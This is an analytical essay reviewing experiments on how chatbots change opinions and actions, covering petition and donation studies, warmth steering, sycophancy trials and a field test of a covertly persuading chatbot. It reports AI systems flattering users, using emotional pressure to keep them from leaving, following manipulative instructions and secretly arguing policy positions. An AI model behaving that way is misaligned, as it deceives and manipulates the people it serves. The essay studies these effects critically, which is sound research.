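Facts may still have contributed to signing. The issue-information strategy had about 80% of the average effect of the other strategies, and no group talked to a model that had to persuade without facts. In every strategy, the model also tried to get the person to sign, while the control group's conversation was unrelated to the petition. Much of the effect may come from being asked to sign, which would explain why the choice of strategy mattered so little.

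### Persuading the unconvinced and mobilizing supporters

The correlation could also be missing because the conversations changed different people in different ways. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among supporters, defined as people who had rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale. Supporters had little room to move up the scale, but a check suggested that this ceiling did not explain the pattern.

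A made-up example shows what this does to the averages. Suppose half of the participants are unconvinced and half are supporters:

| | Facts about the issue | Making a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change, unconvinced | +1.0 point | +0.2 points |
| Opinion change, supporters | 0 | 0 |
| Signing, unconvinced | 0 | 0 |
| Signing, supporters | +32 pp | +42 pp |
| **Average opinion change** | **+0.5 points** | **+0.1 points** |
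| **Average effect on signing** | **+16 pp** | **+21 pp** |

The facts strategy was five times as effective at changing opinions but less effective at producing signatures, possibly only because the people it persuaded started too far from supporting the petition. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale still opposes it. If most participants had started at 4 or 5, the same one-point change might have led many of them to sign, and the facts strategy would have done well on both measures.

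On this reading, changing someone's opinion can lead to action, but a single conversation rarely moves an opponent far enough to act. This is compatible with the researchers' interpretation, which draws on a distinction in political science between persuasion and mobilization. People who already agree don't need more reasons, but they may need a plan or encouragement to act. An evaluator could learn more by calculating the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action separately for supporters and for everyone else. If strategies that changed more opinions among people near the middle also produced more signatures from them, the claim of separate mechanisms would be much weaker.

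### Donations with a fundraiser and with an adviser

The last of the expert-persuader experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested a different action, donating to charity. They recruited 18 canvassers from a UK company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants talked by text to one of these canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about something non-political. Each then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6% of the bonus (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI by 21.3% (16.6 to 26.0). The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but more of the AI's advantage came from donors giving larger amounts.

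The AI's prompt told it to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This was the second kind of information in the petition study, so the result is another reason not to rule out that facts can move people to act. But it doesn't show that the facts caused the donations, because no group talked to the same model without those facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find the cause by asking people to rate their conversation partner on seven mechanisms, which matched the seven single strategies in the petition study. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its largest leads were 15.0 points out of 100 on helping people plan their donation and 12.6 points on drawing them into growing commitments, compared with 10.3 points on the strategy in its prompt. These ratings can't identify the pathway, because all seven were higher for the AI. The AI may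 have worked mainly through strategies it had no instructions to use, but people who have just given money may also rate everything about the conversation highly. The researchers raise a similar concern.

About 4.5 months later, the same people received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. This doesn't necessarily mean that the conversation's effect on their views had worn off, because people may feel that one donation is enough. An effect that fades also matters less for an action than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the first donation, and a savings customer still has the account after forgetting why it seemed attractive.

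In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found an AI's advice convincing but did not donate more. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation after discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discussing it with another participant, or receiving no advice. They rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice and said it had changed their minds more. Average donations were £25.8 with AI advice, £28.3 with human advice and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were not significant.

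The sample was large enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the fundraising experiment. An increase of 21.3% of the prize would be about £21, but the 95% interval for the effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, was roughly −£10 to £1.

The main difference is that only the fundraising AI had a goal. The adviser's instructions described the decision and required it to stay on topic. When the researchers asked the same model to divide the money itself, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. When advising people, however, it usually went along with what they already wanted. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the humans' £35.9. An adviser who agrees with people may seem convincing without changing what they do.

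The stakes and the comparison groups also differed. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away part of a £97 prize, even if people only have a chance of winning the prize. Participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment knew when they were talking to an AI, while those in the fundraising experiment weren't told. No experiment has changed only the adviser's goal, so the evidence doesn't show how much each difference matters.

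The AI adviser also shared facts about the charity more often than the human advisers, and wrote about eight times as many words. Evidently, more information isn't enough to change a decision if it doesn't push people in a particular direction. The ratings again didn't separate one quality from another. People who found the AI more trustworthy also tended to find it more rational (a correlation of 0.80) and its advice better (0.76), so these ratings probably reflect a general impression of the adviser.

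Sometimes a study finds a change in opinions but not in actions because its action measure doesn't match the opinion. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants chose between two invented supplements. Of those who initially preferred the one the model argued against, 55% switched after talking to a model given manipulative instructions, compared with 46% who read information cards. Among all participants, 11.0% of the model group and 9.7% of the card group gave up part of their bonus for a trial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the trial was for whichever supplement the person now preferred, so people could buy one whether or not they had switched, and the measure would miss a change in which supplement they bought. The petition study doesn't have this flaw, because everyone could sign only the petition that the model had argued for.

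### When can an opinion stand in for an action?

Researchers measure opinions partly because actions are often slow, rare or expensive to record. Similarly, a cancer trial may measure whether tumors shrink, because waiting to see who survives takes years. A measure that substitutes for another outcome is called a surrogate outcome.

The classic test of a surrogate is Prentice's criterion. As *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains, it requires the treatment and the final outcome to be independent once the surrogate is known. With T for the conversation, S for the opinion afterwards and Y for signing:

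Y ⊥ T | S

Among people who end up with the same opinion, those who talked to the persuasive chatbot must therefore be no more likely to sign than those in the control group.

The second petition experiment almost certainly fails this test. The conversations raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations on average. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so the steepest straight line that can relate signing to opinion rises by 50 points per standard deviation of opinion. The opinion change therefore predicts a rise in signing of at most

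0.15 × 50 = 7.5 pp

and the actual rise was 19.7 points. A curved relationship or a crude opinion scale could account for some of the gap, but probably not for 12 points. Most of the effect seems to have bypassed the opinions that the researchers measured, which fits the finding that signing rose mainly among people who already agreed.

Even if the whole effect did run through opinion, opinion could still be a poor surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example that we can adapt to a petition. Let T be 1 for people who have the conversation and 0 for everyone else, and let U be their enthusiasm for the cause beforehand:

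opinion = T + U

willingness to sign = opinion + U

The conversation affects willingness only through opinion, and raises both by 1. In the control group, opinion equals U, so willingness is always twice opinion. An evaluator who relied on this relationship would see opinion rise by 1 and predict that willingness would rise by 2, double the true effect. The same confounding undermines mediation analysis.

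Medical researchers therefore also ask whether treatments that produce larger improvements in the surrogate produce larger improvements in the final outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tumor disappearance before breast cancer surgery, which fails this test. Patients whose tumors disappeared had less than half the risk of a later relapse or other serious event. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumor disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events, so it was almost no help in judging which treatment was better.

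The equivalent test in the petition study is the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. The squared correlations imply that opinion effects explain 0.3% and 3% of the variation in signing effects, but the study had too few conditions for these figures to be precise enough to settle the matter. The strategies also ranked differently on the two outcomes. A company or regulator that tested the eight strategies only on opinions would have rated issue information among the most powerful, although it was the weakest at getting people to sign.

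An intervention can even improve a surrogate while worsening the outcome it stands in for. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, but was later found in trials to increase the risk of cardiac death. A chatbot could similarly improve people's opinion of a savings product but push them so hard to open an account that fewer of them did.

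Statistical checks may not reveal that a surrogate is misleading. Chen used early customer behavior as a surrogate to predict purchases in an email marketing experiment with 64,000 people. The estimated effect was off by about 25%, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test designed to catch the problem detected it in 11% of random splits of the data.

A surrogate can also stop working when treatments change. According to Buyse and colleagues, the time before colorectal cancer worsened explained 98% of the variation in survival effects across 10 early trials, but only 46% across 22 later ones, when patients had more options for further treatment. To predict actions from opinions, an evaluator would need many experiments that measured both, using similar models and actions, and would have to repeat some as the models changed.

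## How much does emotional engagement change what users do?

The petition and fundraising experiments varied the information and appeals in a model's messages. Other researchers have instead made a model warmer, more personal or more agreeable. These changes reliably alter how people feel about the model and what they say they will do. Fewer studies have recorded what people actually did, and those usually found small effects or none. Most of the manipulations also changed the content of the replies, so even a clear effect may not be due to emotional engagement.

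### Warmth as a dose

The most precise manipulation so far comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

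steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with the user with one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking replies included humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and personal interest in the user. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1 70B (λ above 0) makes such replies more likely, and subtracting it (λ below 0) makes them less likely. At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual.

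A prompt can also make a model friendlier, but users can undo this by asking for a different style. When simulated users did so halfway through a conversation, the relationship-seeking scores of prompted models dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale, while those of strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses between λ = −1 and λ = 1, and either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. They also randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. The table shows average differences on 0–100 scales, with asterisks for those that were not statistically significant:

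| Users' ratings | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding models | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Model is engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* |
| Model is likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Model is helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

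Appeal and attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. An evaluator who compared only the unsteered model with the warmest one would therefore have underestimated how much effect warmth can have. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28.

The appeal also faded. Users found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as they tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. But sadness at the end of each week's conversations was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking models, and it grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the model more while liking it less. Most of the growth came in the final week, however, when everyone was about to lose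 access, so the end of the study may explain it better than steadily deepening attachment.

After four weeks, warmth had no effect on emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but very small average effects.

The researchers also tested attachment by letting participants choose at the end whether to finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Overall, 44% said goodbye, with no significant average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. The rate was highest for moderately warm models but also rose for the coldest ones, so the averages hid the pattern. A goodbye may also reflect politeness rather than attachment. Goodbyes were about twice as common after a month as in a second trial, where 1,506 other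 people had only one session, though this comparison was not randomized.

None of this shows whether a warm model is better at persuading people to take a particular action. Participants in the trial also discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity each week, which would test this directly, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

There is better evidence that emotional appeals can keep people in a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review, describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One chatbot told the user that it existed only for them. Such messages significantly increased engagement in a general sample. Continuing to engage with the chatbot is an action, but the effect may not carry over to actions outside the conversation, such as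 buying a savings product.

### Does a warmer model also give different information?

If steering changes only the model's warmth, its total effect on users comes through the emotional pathway. Kirk and colleagues checked for other changes by running the steered model on 12 standard benchmarks. Within the trial's dose range, most scores for knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's, so steering did little damage to the model's knowledge.

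Raising λ made the model agree with people more readily. Its average score on tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but the increase was steady across the doses. A model that agrees more will probably correct fewer mistakes and raise fewer objections, which changes the information users receive as well as how they feel.

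Steering therefore controls the model's warmth more precisely than it isolates the effect of emotional engagement. If the outcome depends on objections the warm model never raised, steering violates the exclusion restriction. This is a bigger problem when the outcome is a purchase than when it is a rating of how sad people are to stop talking. Equal helpfulness ratings don't rule the problem out, because users can't take into account a missing warning they didn't know they needed. An evaluator could count the claims and disagreements at each steering strength, or vary warmth and agreement separately.

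### Voice, topic and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured their loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

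None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed. With about 327 people per mode or topic, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so smaller effects remain possible. The trial had no group without AI, as De Freitas points out, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

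People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of condition, but nobody randomized how much time they spent on it. A person having a lonely month may turn to the chatbot more often and still be lonely at the end of it, even if the extra conversations had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would remove only part of this problem, because it can't account for later events, such as a friend moving away in the second week.

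*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, did find a pattern by topic. It compared participants' stated preferences for talking to humans or AI about personal issues, measured before and after the four weeks. Among people assigned personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had smaller effects, and non-personal ones almost none. Because topics were randomly assigned, the difference between them is better evidence of a causal effect than the association with time spent. Still, these are stated preferences, and the paper gives no statistical test of the differences between topics.

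The steering trial supports the same conclusion. Emotional topics raised reliance on the model by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did. This may reflect practical advice rather than a stronger bond, because the reliance measure included whether people had used the model's information or acted on its advice. A conversation about someone's job or health usually contains advice they can act on that week, while a debate about government policy rarely does.

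### When the model takes the user's side

Validation is part of the emotional pathway as defined here, and sycophantic models provide a lot of it. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed with GPT-4o a real conflict they had with someone they knew. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends than people who talked to the critical version.

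This result is harder to interpret because the study compared a supportive model with a critical one, with no neutral model and no group that decided without AI. The supportive model may have made people less willing to repair the relationship, or the critical one may have made them more willing. The study also measured what participants intended to do and did not record whether they apologized.

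The supportive model's replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An earlier experiment in the same paper partly separates the effect of a reply's content from the effect of its warmth. In that experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where an online forum had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. The researchers wrote each reply in two styles with the same content, one machine-like and one like a close friend. Whether the reply supported them had large effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. The friendly style did not influence these judgments, although it affected how people saw the model.

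In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to give a stranger or how to invest. Most of the decisions had real money at stake. For each one, participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after a short chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

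If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favor, it should widen the gap between those who lean up and those who lean down:

| Before deciding | Share of chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

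The ordinary chatbot favored the user's side but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. It probably did so by raising points people had overlooked, since it also made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this benefit. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

The results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since more sycophancy left people closer to their original view in both studies. The no-chat group shows that sycophantic advice isn't necessarily worse than none. But the conversations lasted at most four minutes and dealt mainly with economic decisions, so they are a poor test of what happens when someone brings a quarrel to a chatbot they have confided in for months.

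Conlon and Schwardmann also found that, of the parts of sycophancy they compared across tasks, the share of supporting arguments best predicted the size of the gap and flattery predicted it least. This is only an association, but it agrees with the randomized comparison of friendly and machine-like replies. The arguments an agreeable model leaves out may affect decisions more than its warmth does. If so, much of the harm from sycophancy comes through the information pathway.

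Whether validation brings users back depends on the setting. In the live-conflict experiment, people rated themselves 13% more likely to use the supportive model again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less inclined to choose it for a later task. The results may differ because people want support in a quarrel but not when a wrong answer costs them money.

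### Testing a mediation claim: where does the 41% come from?

Only one of the sycophancy experiments, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), followed people for weeks. In the three-week study, most of the 1,364 American participants discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. A fourth group used no AI and completed only the first and last surveys.

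Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic model and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. Because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, this difference is a sound estimate of the total effect of using one chatbot rather than the other. It does not show whether satisfaction fell over time. The measure was exploratory, but the researchers planned it in advance. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so there was no sign that the difference in satisfaction had altered behavior.

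The explanation is less secure. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap accounts for 0.079 of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, or 41%. The 95% interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.029 to 0.135 points, which is between 15% and 71% of the difference if we treat 0.19 as exact. Even that wide range allows only for chance and assumes sequential ignorability. Several things could make the assumption false:

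- Someone going through a bad patch with their family may feel less understood by people and also less satisfied with their company, whichever chatbot they use.
- Dissatisfaction may come first. After a disappointing evening with friends, people may conclude that their friends don't understand them.
- The sycophantic model gave more self-focused and less considerate advice. Following it could have caused friction, which would lower satisfaction and make people feel less understood. Because the chatbot causes this confounder, measuring traits at the start of the study would not remove it.
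- The chatbot may have affected satisfaction through other reactions that go along with feeling understood, such as a better mood after each session.

The researchers tested part of the third possibility in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. A single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less, though three weeks of such advice might still have an effect.

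Another result from the same study illustrates the fourth problem. The sycophantic model also made people more inclined to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family. Separate mediation analyses attributed 59% of this effect to feeling understood by the AI, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to positive mood. These shares add up to 141% because the three reactions overlap, so each analysis attributes some of the others' influence to its own mediator.

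The gap is also hard to interpret because it is the difference between how understood people felt by the AI and how understood they felt by other people. The sycophantic model changed the first feeling but had no significant effect on the second. But the second may account for most of the link between the gap and satisfaction.

Suppose that satisfaction rises by 0.37 points for each point people feel better understood by other humans, and that feeling understood by the AI has no effect on it at all. Suppose also that the two feelings vary equally and independently among users of the same chatbot. Only half of the variation in the gap then comes from the human side, so a regression of satisfaction on the gap gives a coefficient of 0.37 ÷ 2 = 0.185. The sycophantic model narrows the gap by 0.43 points, entirely by making people feel better understood by the AI. The estimated indirect effect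 is

−0.43 × 0.185 ≈ −0.08

This matches the published figure, even though the true indirect effect in the example is zero. The example also fits the study's finding that feeling understood by the AI did not, on its own, mediate the drop in satisfaction. If people were judging their friends against the chatbot, those who felt best understood by it should have been the least satisfied with their friends. But the finding doesn't rule out the researchers' explanation, because some people may give high ratings to everything, which could hide such a pattern.

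Entering the two feelings in the regression separately would show which half of the gap the 41% depends on. Other sources of confounding would remain. The main text also gives no value of ρ at which the indirect effect would disappear. The experiment supports the claim that a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied than a neutral one, but the explanation behind the 41% is still a hypothesis.

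### An indirect effect without a total effect

Some studies find no overall effect but still report an emotional mechanism. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as the mechanism by which chatbots affect human relationships.

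The analysis relies on existing differences in participants' desire to connect, which nobody randomized, so it doesn't estimate an indirect effect of the chatbot in the sense used so far. People with a strong desire to connect may differ from others in many ways that affect both how they see a chatbot and how they describe its influence.

The outcome measure also differed from the one in the overall comparison. The researchers measured the size of the impact as each answer's distance from the neutral midpoint of 4, so answers of 6 (helpful) and 2 (harmful) both score 2. The score can therefore be high even if the chatbot helps as many people as it harms. It can also be high if some participants tend to choose answers far from the midpoint, and those participants might also rate the chatbot as more human.

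The trial was also small, with about 90 people per group. At that size, a simple comparison would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the drop in satisfaction in the sycophancy study. Finding no overall effect is therefore weak evidence that companion chatbots have no effect.

Even when a study randomizes the treatment and measures both effects on the same outcome, it can detect a real indirect effect without detecting a total effect. One reason is that the total effect is harder to detect. Suppose a warm chatbot raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations and each standard deviation of trust raises the outcome by 0.4, so the total effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With 100 people per group, an evaluator has about a 29% chance of detecting the total effect, but about a 94% chance of detecting both the chatbot's effect on trust and the link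 between trust and the outcome. If that second link isn't causal and comes from an unmeasured trait such as temperament, the evaluator has a 94% chance of finding a pathway that doesn't exist.

Another possibility is that the effects of two pathways cancel out. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes to a chatbot collecting for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities, or between emotional and rational appeals.

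Pessimistic chatbots seemed less trustworthy, by 0.22 points, and less competent, by 0.37. Each point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each point of competence with €0.92 more. Multiplying the links as in a mediation analysis gives

(−0.22 × €0.97) + (−0.37 × €0.92) ≈ −€0.55

On these figures, pessimism should have reduced donations. Instead, people gave slightly more to the pessimistic chatbots, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. If the calculation is right, some other effect of pessimism, such as distress about the animals, must have raised donations by more than €0.55.

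But participants rated the chatbot only after deciding how much to give, so the decision may have influenced the ratings. The researchers also told pessimistic chatbots to talk about loss and death, optimistic ones to describe successes, and rational ones to use statistics, so any offsetting effect could have come from this information rather than the personalities. Every participant met a chatbot that asked for money in one of eight ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether an emotional appeal works better than no appeal.

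If the total effect really is zero, users didn't change their behavior on average, even if there is an indirect effect. Knowing about the indirect effect can still be useful. For example, if a warm chatbot gains sales by building trust but loses as many by seeming unprofessional, the company could raise sales by making it sound more professional.

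## What happens to these effects in ordinary use?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the subject of the conversation and paid people to take part. People using a chatbot at home choose their own subjects, and few of their conversations concern any particular policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that tested how much of the persuasive effect remains under these conditions.

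Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot built to argue covertly against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for earlier views, the margin of error would be about 0.085 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be zero or as high as 0.12, a third of the estimate for the open conversation.

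Timing may explain part of the gap between the open and covert effects. The effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect shrank to the same proportion, it would be 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

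### From assignment to action

A chatbot can change what a user does only if the user gets that chatbot, meets the topic, attends to the argument, changes their mind and acts. A survey experiment forces some of these steps:

| Step | Survey experiment | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Being assigned | The researcher picks the model | The user or a company picks it |
| Meeting the topic | Everyone does | Only some users raise it |
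| Attending | The task requires several messages | The user can skim or change the subject |
| Changing | Left to the user | Left to the user |
| Acting | The chance comes right after the chat | The chance may come weeks later or never |

The losses multiply. Suppose that 30% of users raise a topic, half of them take in the argument, and those who do shift by 0.2 standard deviations. The average shift among all users is

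0.30 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03

A survey experiment with the same argument would measure a shift close to 0.2, because almost everyone would encounter the topic and pay attention to it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under this kind of forced exposure.

Campaigns can start conversations themselves, but voters may not reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbots texted voters. Only 1.7% replied, although 10 to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, the campaign would have shifted about 0.4% of the voters it texted (0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.4).

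The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. This suggests that which subjects a company's chatbot brings up could matter more than how well it argues.

### Everyone assigned, or only those exposed?

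Kalla's covert effect is best read as an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to one chatbot with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not the topic came up. Because assignment was random, the two groups are comparable, and the difference between them estimates what would happen if a company secretly gave all its users such a chatbot. It doesn't measure how persuasive the covert arguments were to the people who received them.

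An evaluator can estimate that second effect by dividing:

effect among the exposed = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share exposed

This requires an exclusion restriction, that being assigned the covert chatbot changes nothing for users who never meet its arguments. The assumption is plausible here, because the chatbot argued only when the topic arose. The unmodified chatbot must also not make the covert arguments. The result then depends heavily on how many people raised the topic:

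| Share of users exposed | Implied effect among them (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If one user in ten raised the policy, the covert arguments worked about as well on those users as the open conversation did on its participants. If everyone raised it, they worked about a tenth as well. Dividing the measured effect by the share of users exposed would also divide the margin of error by that share. With 10% exposed, a margin of 0.085 becomes 0.85, making the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

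Political scientists face the same problem with speeches and broadcasts. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political blame and donations, calculates a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who act because a message reached them, out of those who would not otherwise have acted. The same data give a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could have reached everybody in the average county, and 9.45% if it could have reached only a tenth of them.

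Because users choose what to ask, those who ask about an economic policy may be easier or harder to persuade than those who don't. Comparing the two groups could therefore give a wrong estimate of the model's effect.

It is fairer to compare people who raised the topic with the covert chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one. Until the topic first comes up, the two chatbots should behave alike, so the same sorts of people should raise it in both groups. After that, the covert replies may encourage some users to return to it and discourage others. The evaluator should therefore group people by whether they ever raised the topic, not by how often they did.

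### Why was the covert effect so small?

Kalla emphasizes the explanation that exposure is rare, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. There are two other possible explanations. The covert style may itself be weak, because a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't press its case, ask for agreement or keep returning to the subject. Or the chatbot's arguments may have contained fewer facts, because its replies also had to answer the user's question.

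The explanation that exposure is rare doesn't show which pathway matters, because rare exposure reduces all of them equally. A weak covert style would suggest that the persuasion pathway matters, and a shortage of facts would suggest that the information pathway does.

To separate them, an evaluator needs to know how many users raised the topic and how many claims they received. It would also help to require some people to discuss the policy with the covert chatbot, and to match its claims to those of the open one for half of them:

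| Main explanation | Covert chatbot, topic required | The same, with claims matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rare exposure | About 0.36 | About 0.36 |
| Covert style | Small | Small |
| Weaker arguments | Small | About 0.36 |

Evidence suggests that hiding the aim doesn't always weaken persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's warnings about persuasive AI roughly halved its effect, so a user who suspects nothing may be easier to persuade. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports research on undisclosed advertising in chatbot replies, in which many participants felt an AI had affected their decisions. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot sold sponsored books about as well without a label as with one. But everyone in that experiment had come to choose a book, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for the topic to come up. Rare exposure therefore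 probably helps explain Kalla's result, though this comparison doesn't rule out the other two explanations.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate AI's persuasive risk to democracies. Kalla had also worked on the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In such a comparison, the chatbot and the advertisement get equal attention. Outside a study, an advertisement can reach people who never asked for it, whereas people usually have to reply to a chatbot for it to persuade them.

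The conclusion is well supported for a general-purpose assistant that secretly argues about one policy, because the experiment measured this case directly and the gap remains large even under a generous reading of the uncertainty. The ten-to-one ratio is much less general, since it comes from one custom-built chatbot, one policy and eight weeks. People may ask about candidates far more often in the last week before an election, and a different chatbot could bring up the subject without being asked. Over years, users may also grow more trusting or learn to ignore the chatbot's opinions.

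A small average effect can also matter when an assistant has many users. If the true effect were 1 percentage point, an assistant with 10 million users would change the answers of 100,000 people. That could be enough to decide a close election, but Kalla's experiment can't reliably distinguish an effect this small from zero.

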